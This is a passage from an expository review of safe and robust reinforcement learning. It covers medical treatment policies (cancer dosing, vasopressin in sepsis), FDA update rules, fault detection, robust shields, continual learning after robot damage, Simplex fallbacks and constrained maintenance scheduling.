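| Learned, nominal training | 50.4 (0.2%) | 17.5 (29%) |
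| Learned, robust training | 48.5 (0%) | 25.1 (at most 1.7%) |

Robust training lost only two months under nominal conditions and prevented nearly all of the harm in the worst case. The opponent was the strongest in the tests, and during training the dynamics were still drawn at random for half of the months.

Errors in PSA readings also reduced performance substantially. With random errors of up to about 20 per cent, the nominally trained policy's result fell from 50.4 to 33.0 months, while a policy trained with such errors reached 44.5 months. The forced-treatment rule became unreliable because it uses measured PSA, and a falsely low reading can delay treatment until after the cancer has progressed.

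These results show what robust training can do when the uncertainty is in a few known parameters. Xie and colleagues measured harm but did not set a limit on it. Every virtual patient also follows the same equations, with just two kinds of cancer cell, so none has a tumour that develops a new form of resistance outside that model.

### Vasopressin in 232 hospitals

OVISS used much broader data than the other sepsis studies. Kalimouttou and colleagues trained a policy on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin, and evaluated it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. Doctors gave vasopressin to 31 per cent of these patients. The policy would have given it to 87 per cent, usually sooner and while the patient was on a lower dose of norepinephrine.

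After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of death were 19 per cent lower when care matched the policy. Importance sampling also favoured the policy. However, the link with mortality was no longer statistically significant when the analysis used two-hour blocks, equal weights for the parts of the reward, or a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99.

The E-value was 1.46, which means a fairly weak hidden factor could explain the result. It would need to make doctors 46 per cent more likely to follow the policy and patients correspondingly less likely to die. Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest that early vasopressin may be a sign of more vigilant care, which could save lives whichever drug the patient receives. They found no effect in two checks where none should exist, which is somewhat reassuring.

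Randomised trials suggest a smaller benefit. *ABC'S of AI* cites a relative risk of death of 0.95 (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04) for vasopressin and similar drugs, and therefore advises caution about OVISS. Timing could still matter, since most of those trials did not test when to start the drugs. In an interview for CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, intensive-care physician Natalie Achamallah points out that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

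### Prospective studies

The AI Clinician has reached hospital wards, but only for observation. The protocol for Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* covers four intensive-care units in two UK hospital trusts. The evaluation is meant to check that the software runs reliably in real time while clinicians continue to choose the doses.

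According to MedPath, clinicians in the follow-up study, *AI Clinician XP2*, judge whether each suggested dose is appropriate, whether they will change their prescription, and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give the dose automatically. The registry entry lists 64 planned participants, gives the study's status as unknown, and has not been updated since February 2023. Both studies can reveal impractical or alarming advice, but neither randomly assigns patients to treatment with or without the policy, so they cannot measure its effect on survival.

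The VASSPR trial, in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho, addresses the question OVISS raised about when to start vasopressin. According to the trial's *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan*, hospitals switch at random between starting vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors is low and waiting until that dose is four times as high. The main outcome is death within 28 days. Because the trial tests two fixed thresholds, a good result for early treatment would support OVISS's advice to start earlier but not its hour-by-hour decisions.

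### US rules on updating the software

A hospital treatment policy needs updates as patients and practice change, but each update could introduce a new fault. The US FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how manufacturers of AI-enabled devices can get some changes approved in advance. The plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will assess them. If the FDA accepts it, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

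Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also covers labelling and quality systems, and that some changes still require a new submission. The law firm Knobbe points out that FDA guidance is not legally binding.

For a sepsis policy, a plan might allow the manufacturer to refit the dynamics model every six months if the new version stays within its cost limit on recent patients from every participating hospital. That test would depend on off-policy evaluation, which becomes harder once doctors follow the software. If they follow the old policy at 95 per cent of steps, and the new version recommends a different treatment at two of ten steps, at most 17 records in 10,000 would match the new version at every step.

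Reports of harm are also less informative here than for an insulin pump. A torn insulin tube leaves physical evidence, but a septic shock patient's death after poor advice may look like any other death from sepsis. To detect a rise in mortality, hospitals would have to compare outcomes across many patients and account for how ill they were, which is again difficult because the records are incomplete.

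## Detecting change, adapting and falling back

A worst-case guarantee can stop being useful in two ways. The dynamics may leave the uncertainty set, for example when a joint locks on a robot whose engineers planned only for weak motors. Or engineers, trying to prevent this, may widen the set so far that no useful policy is feasible, as with the two-mode machine once its slow mode became too risky. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that design, testing and verification always leave gaps like these, so the system also needs some protection while it runs.

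The system can detect the change, restrict its actions, re-estimate the dynamics, learn again, switch to a fallback or wait for repair. Most of these responses depend on detection, which takes time.

### Detecting the change

Monitoring the cost itself can reveal a change, but only after harm has occurred. In fast mode, the two-mode machine has an incident on 2 per cent of steps when new and 5 per cent when worn. If an operator counts incidents in blocks of 500 steps, a new machine averages 10 per block and a worn one 25.

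| Alarm threshold | New machine sets off the alarm | Worn machine sets off the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 16 incidents | 5% of blocks | 98% of blocks |
| 20 incidents | 0.3% of blocks | 87% of blocks |

The higher threshold nearly eliminates false alarms but misses a worn machine in one block in eight. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same trade-off for teams of simulated agents.

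Signals other than harm can give an earlier warning. *The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026) disturbed running systems in 168 trials and compared monitoring individual state transitions with monitoring reward. The transition monitor took a median of 42 observation windows to detect the disturbance, and the reward monitor took 184. Reward adds up over whole episodes, so damage has to accumulate before the total changes.

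Some faults leave no trace in either signal. HealthNet, for example, could not detect a weak motor in an idle joint. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, deal with such faults by testing actuators before the next task is known:

1. The system sends test commands to an actuator and compares the response with the responses its model predicts for a healthy and a faulty one.
2. It updates the probability that each actuator is the faulty one.
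3. If the evidence favours a fault, it estimates how much of the actuator's strength remains.
4. For each possible task, it corrects the policy and computes a lower bound on the return. If the bound is too low, it uses a fallback.

The correction multiplies each command by E[g]/E[g²], where g is the uncertain remaining strength. If g is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1, the factor is 1.2, so the actuator delivers either 60 or 120 per cent of the intended force. This factor minimises the average squared error, but near a person, delivering 120 per cent could be much worse than delivering 60.

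In simulated tests with two extra trials for recovery, the method detected 76 per cent of faults, compared with 60 per cent for the next best method. Across six types of simulated robot, detection ranged from 99.5 per cent on a swimmer to 16.5 per cent on a humanoid. The return still fell below the supposed lower bound in 15 per cent of cases. The method also assumes that only one actuator has changed and that this actuator keeps a known minimum strength, which excludes a motor that has failed completely. The bound applies to reward, so enforcing a cost limit would need a separate upper bound on cost.

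*DARLING* (2026) also runs tests at intervals and restarts learning when it detects a change. It picks the test actions uniformly at random, which would be hard to justify on a machine that can injure someone.

### Blocking actions with a robust shield

A shield, like the program that checked insulin doses, checks actions before the system carries them out. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build a shield that keeps the probability of ever breaking a safety rule below a chosen level, even when the exact transition dynamics are unknown.

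They start with a simulator. For every state and action, they sample many next states and compute a confidence interval for the probability of each one. The intervals together form a rectangular uncertainty set 𝒫. The next step is to compute, for every state, the lowest risk of an eventual violation that any policy can guarantee:

$$\beta(s)=\min_a\ \max_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,\beta(s')$$

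with β = 1 in states that break the rule. While the system runs, the shield keeps a *violation budget* y, the probability of a violation that it can still allow. Each possible next state s′ gets its own budget v(s′), which must be at least β(s′). The shield permits a random choice of actions only if the expected next budget is at most y under the worst probabilities in the intervals.

For example, suppose a robot has a budget of 0.05 and can take either a completely safe detour or a shortcut. The shortcut leads to a narrow corridor with a probability between 0.3 and 0.4, and otherwise to open floor. β is 0.2 in the corridor and zero on open floor. In the worst case the shortcut uses 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 of budget, which is too much, so the shield lets the robot take it with a probability of at most 0.05 / 0.08 = 0.625. If more samples narrow the interval to between 0.3 and 0.32, this limit rises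 to about 0.78.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, at the confidence level chosen for the intervals, every policy that obeys the shield meets the safety requirement, even during learning. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the shield barely reduces reward compared with the best policy that is safe for the whole set. Earlier shields for interval models were more restrictive because they blocked or allowed each action outright.

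The experiments tested the shield on media streaming, a grid world with bombs, and Pacman, with two versions of each and between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action. The shield met the safety requirement wherever it could be built. A shield that used the estimated probabilities without intervals often failed with small or moderate samples. In the slippery version of Pacman, however, small samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the requirement.

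This set, like others built from confidence intervals, covers sampling error but not later wear. Engineers could also sample from simulators of worn machines and widen the intervals to cover them all, but the shield would then block more actions on a new machine.

### Re-estimating the dynamics

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, update the shield's model as the system runs. The model predicts the next state as a weighted sum:

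$$\hat s_{t+1}=\sum_i b_i\,g_i(s_t,a_t)$$

The functions g_i are neural networks trained in advance on many versions of the system. When friction or mass changes, the robot only has to refit the weights b_i to its observed movements, which is an ordinary least-squares problem. The policy receives the same weights as an input.

Whenever the robot is close enough to danger, the shield samples several actions from the policy and predicts where each would lead. It then subtracts a safety margin that grows when recent predictions have been wrong. Because the margin adjusts only after errors occur, it may be too small for the first few steps after a sudden fault.

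If no sampled action passes, the shield picks the least bad one. The safety theorem includes this case in its bound on the long-run share of unsafe steps, which is δ + ε(1 − δ). Here δ is the chance that a prediction error exceeds the margin, and ε accounts for the failure to find a safe action. With δ at 2 per cent, as in the tests, and ε at 10 per cent, the bound is 11.8 per cent. The theorem gives no guarantee if ε is 1, because the bound is then 100 per cent.

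Kwon and colleagues trained simulated robots with gravity, friction, mass and two other parameters set between 0.3 and 1.7, then tested them with extra obstacles and parameters set from 0.15 to 0.3 or from 1.7 to 2.5. Combined with training that discouraged costly actions, the shield balanced return and safety better than six other methods, even though those methods received the true parameters. The shield increased running time by 5 to 45 per cent. The parameters changed only between episodes, so the tests did not cover parts failing halfway through a task.

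### Learning again after damage

If a robot loses a leg, refitting a few weights may not be enough, and the policy may have to learn a new way to move. If a technician then repairs the leg, the robot needs its old gait back. Neural networks often lose earlier skills while learning new ones, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*.

In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether policies can relearn without forgetting and without breaking a safety limit. They removed the front or back leg of a simulated robot called HalfCheetah, or the front or back pair of legs of a four-legged one called Ant, and restored them later. The robot's condition changed every million steps, for eight million steps in total. The robots earned reward for moving forward and incurred a cost of 1 for each step above a speed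 limit, which was 3.21 m/s for HalfCheetah and 2.62 m/s for Ant.

The comparison covered eight methods:

- PPO is a standard algorithm that ignores the limit.
- CPO (Constrained Policy Optimization), PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID enforce the limit. The last two use a multiplier, and CPPO-PID adjusts it with a controller that reacts faster to violations.
- PPO+EWC adds *elastic weight consolidation*, which penalises changes to network weights that mattered in earlier conditions.
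- Experience replay mixes old data into each update.
- Safe EWC is PPO+EWC with five times the cost subtracted from the reward.
- CF-EWC instead protects old weights less if they came with high costs.

The table gives averages over five random seeds. Forgetting is the reward lost on returning to an earlier condition, as a share of the range of rewards. Cost is the total during training, averaged over visits to each condition.

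| Method | HalfCheetah reward | Forgetting | Cost | Ant reward | Forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 3,282 | 0.02 | 9,181 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 2,709 | 0.30 | 886 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 0.28 | 831 | 2,676 | 0.00 | 1,010 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 | 2,689 | 0.01 | 801 |
| PPO+EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 3,645 | 0.01 | 11,062 |
| Experience replay | 505 | 0.17 | 667 | – | – | – |
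| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 2,690 | 0.05 | 312 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.22 | 6,294 | 3,740 | 0.01 | 11,209 |

Retaining the ability to run did not keep the robots under the limit. PPO+EWC and CF-EWC had costs more than ten times CPO's, while CPO forgot the most on both robots. Safe EWC had the lowest cost on both. Its lead is clear on Ant but uncertain on HalfCheetah, where its cost had a standard deviation of 452. Forgetting was generally low on Ant because most methods were still improving when they met a condition again.

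Safe EWC, though, uses a fixed penalty weight instead of enforcing a limit, and somebody has to guess that weight. The weight of 5 worked badly in a third task, where a robot arm had to close a tap, press a button or shut a drawer without tipping a mug of coffee. Safe EWC succeeded in 14 per cent of attempts, while CPO succeeded in 85 per cent but incurred almost three times the safety cost.

The speed limit is also an odd test of safety after damage, because losing a leg makes a robot less likely to exceed it, while damage to real equipment more often makes safety limits harder to keep. CPO's cost on HalfCheetah was 832 with both legs and 39 without the front one.

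Coursey and colleagues assume that changes are abrupt and their timing is known. Real wear is often gradual, and a detector would add delays and false alarms. If the robot can also identify which condition has returned, engineers could store a separate policy for each condition and avoid forgetting altogether. The paper's safety limits apply on average, so the policy may sometimes break them.

That last assumption matters most just after a change. CPO's violations rose sharply both times the arm switched to the button task, although the rule about the mug had stayed the same. A limit on the finished policy does not count violations during relearning, but on a real machine every one of them damages something or puts someone at risk. At 20 actions a second, a million steps take about 14 hours, so a policy that is unsafe for the first tenth of that time runs the machine unsafely for about 1.4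 hours.

*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links such temporary violations to environments that change faster than the policy can adapt. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) therefore adjusts its constraints to predicted conditions, the speed of adaptation and the remaining safety budget. This led to fewer violations than fixed constraints under the strongest changes it tested.

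### Constant caution or a delay in detection

A fixed robust policy gives up some reward every day to avoid the extra risk that an adaptive policy takes between a fault and its detection. Suppose a warehouse robot's brake partially fails once every 200 days, and technicians repair it as soon as they learn of the fault.

| | Parcels a day | Collisions a day, good brake | Collisions a day, faulty brake |
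|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 100 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Cautious driving | 80 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Driving cautiously all the time means delivering 4,000 fewer parcels over the 200 days. Driving normally until someone detects the fault adds 0.045 collisions for each day it goes undetected. If detection takes two days, constant caution prevents 0.09 collisions, which works out to about 44,000 fewer parcels delivered for each collision prevented. If detection takes 20 days, that figure falls to about 4,400.

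If the operator considers a collision as bad as losing 10,000 parcels, the adaptive policy is better as long as detection takes less than about nine days. False alarms shorten this limit. If the detector raises one every ten days, and each inspection takes the robot out of service for a day, the adaptive policy loses 2,000 parcels and has to detect the fault within about four and a half days to remain better.

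The choice also depends on whether the limit applies to the average over the whole period or to every day. Suppose the limit is 0.01 collisions a day. With a two-day delay, the adaptive policy averages 0.0015 a day over the whole period, well within the limit. But its rate is five times the limit on each of the two days with a faulty brake, so it is not feasible if the limit applies every day. If one collision could kill someone, a daily limit is the natural choice, and the robot should drive cautiously unless a brake test before each shift can find the fault.

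Engineers can combine the two approaches. In *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025), Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas observed that a single policy could handle milder changes, such as different mass or friction, but that relearning became necessary when legs came off. It therefore makes sense to include common, mild wear in the uncertainty set, since caution reduces performance only slightly there and detection is slow, and to use a detector for rare, severe faults. A severe fault that can cause serious harm before the detector reacts still belongs in the set.

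### Switching to a simpler controller

The *Simplex architecture* is a standard way to organise a fallback. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. A learned policy can be the high-performance controller, and engineers then need to verify only the other two, simpler parts. Similar fallbacks include a car's minimal risk condition and a clinician who takes over from treatment software.

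The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while it can still prevent harm. Suppose a cart moves at 3 m/s, the safe controller slows it at 1.5 m/s², and the monitor can take half a second to react. The cart travels 1.5 m before braking and 3 m while braking, so the monitor must act at least 4.5 m from an obstacle. If wear halves the braking force, the cart needs 7.5 m. With the monitor still set to 4.5 m, the cart would hit the obstacle at 2.1 m/s.

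The fallback therefore also needs an uncertainty set, which should cover the faults likely to trigger the fallback. Because the safe controller is simple, engineers can more easily calculate its stopping distance for every brake condition in the set.

### Recovery while resources run out

A damaged robot may not have enough energy both to find out what is wrong and to recover. *Distinguish or Homogenize* (Guo and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an underground rescue robot with 14 per cent of its battery left, whose sensors suggest either a methane leak or a fire. Running a test to find out which would use 6 per cent of the battery. Opening ventilation doors would use the same amount, after which a single escape plan would work in both cases.

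The question is how much battery the robot needs to be sure of escaping. For deterministic problems, Guo and Wang compute this by working backwards:

$$B(F,s)=\min\Big\{D(F,s),\ \min_a\max_o\big[c(s,a,o)+B(F_o,s_o)\big]\Big\}$$

F is the set of faults still possible, and D is the cost of the lowest-cost plan that works for all of them from state s. For each action a, the second term adds the action's cost c to the cost remaining after the worst outcome o.

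In the example, suppose escape takes 6 per cent once the robot knows the hazard and 7 per cent after it opens the doors. Testing and then escaping takes 12 per cent, and ventilating and then escaping takes 13, so a robot with 14 per cent can do either. But if a reliable answer takes two tests, the testing option needs 18 per cent and only ventilation is possible. If the robot has already used 6 per cent on an inconclusive first test, the 8 per cent it has left is too little for either option.

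When outcomes are uncertain, Guo and Wang's planner looks a few steps ahead and maximises success under the least favourable fault, while keeping the probability of failure at or below 10 per cent for every plausible fault. They tested it on a simulated computer network with a failing service and on a small grid world with a damaged robot. It beat the best alternative that respected the 10 per cent limit in all four settings, by a large margin in three and a tiny one in the other.

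A method that combined success and failure in one score, using a multiplier, succeeded more often in one grid-world setting but failed up to 32 per cent of the time. Guo and Wang also replaced actions like opening the doors with actions of equal cost that did not make a shared plan possible. The planner's advantage then disappeared, which is good evidence that the original actions produced it. However, the planner needs a list of possible faults and a model of each. A fault missing from the list is outside the planner's uncertainty set, so the 10 per cent limit does not cover it.

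### Scheduling repairs under a risk limit

Maintenance can keep equipment inside the uncertainty set, and scheduling it is a constrained decision problem. *Condition-Based Maintenance for Large-Scale Fleets under Multiple Constraints* (Xuan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) models a fleet of 50 components, each with five levels of wear, the last of which is failure. At each step, the planner decides which components to replace. On average, it may replace at most 25 per step and have at most 10 out of order.

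Treating the fleet as one system would give about 10³⁵ states. Putting a multiplier on each of the two limits splits the problem into 50 small ones that share the same two multipliers. Xuan and colleagues compared the resulting policy with rules for replacing a component as soon as it reaches a given level of wear.

| Policy | Maintenance and failure cost | Replacements | Failed components |
|---|---|---|---|
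| Constrained policy | 20.6 | 14.8 | 9.5 |
| Replace at first sign of wear | 19.3 | 13.3 | 10.7 |
| Replace at second level | 17.5 | 12.3 | 12.0 |
| Replace only after failure | 17.3 | 12.2 | 12.2 |

Only the constrained policy stayed within both limits, and it cost about 7 per cent more than the strictest rule. It replaced more components than a rule that replaces every worn one, so it must sometimes have replaced components in as-new condition. This helps in the model because even a new component can fail at any step except one in which it is being replaced. A real fleet manager would probably look for more reliable components instead.

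Xuan and colleagues assume that the rates of wear are known exactly. The policy leaves little room for error, since 5 per cent more failed components would put the fleet at its limit. A robust version would have to meet the limit at every plausible rate of wear, which would mean more replacements. The limit is also an average over the fleet, so a failed backup pump counts as much as a failed main one.

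If engineers don't know the wear rates, a policy could learn from experience when to replace parts. But *Planning or Learning* (2026) points out that a skipped repair may not cause a failure until hundreds or thousands of steps later. As with the two-mode machine, discounting then gives the policy almost no incentive to prevent the failure.

The choice of deadline can hide risk as well. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of test problems for safe reinforcement learning, includes compressors at a plant that separates air into its component gases. It penalises maintenance that comes too early or after the compressor's mean time to failure. But many machines fail before the mean, including 63 per cent of them if the risk of failure is the same at every age. In that case, a schedule that services every compressor exactly at the deadline would incur no penalty for lateness, yet most of the compressors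 would break down first.
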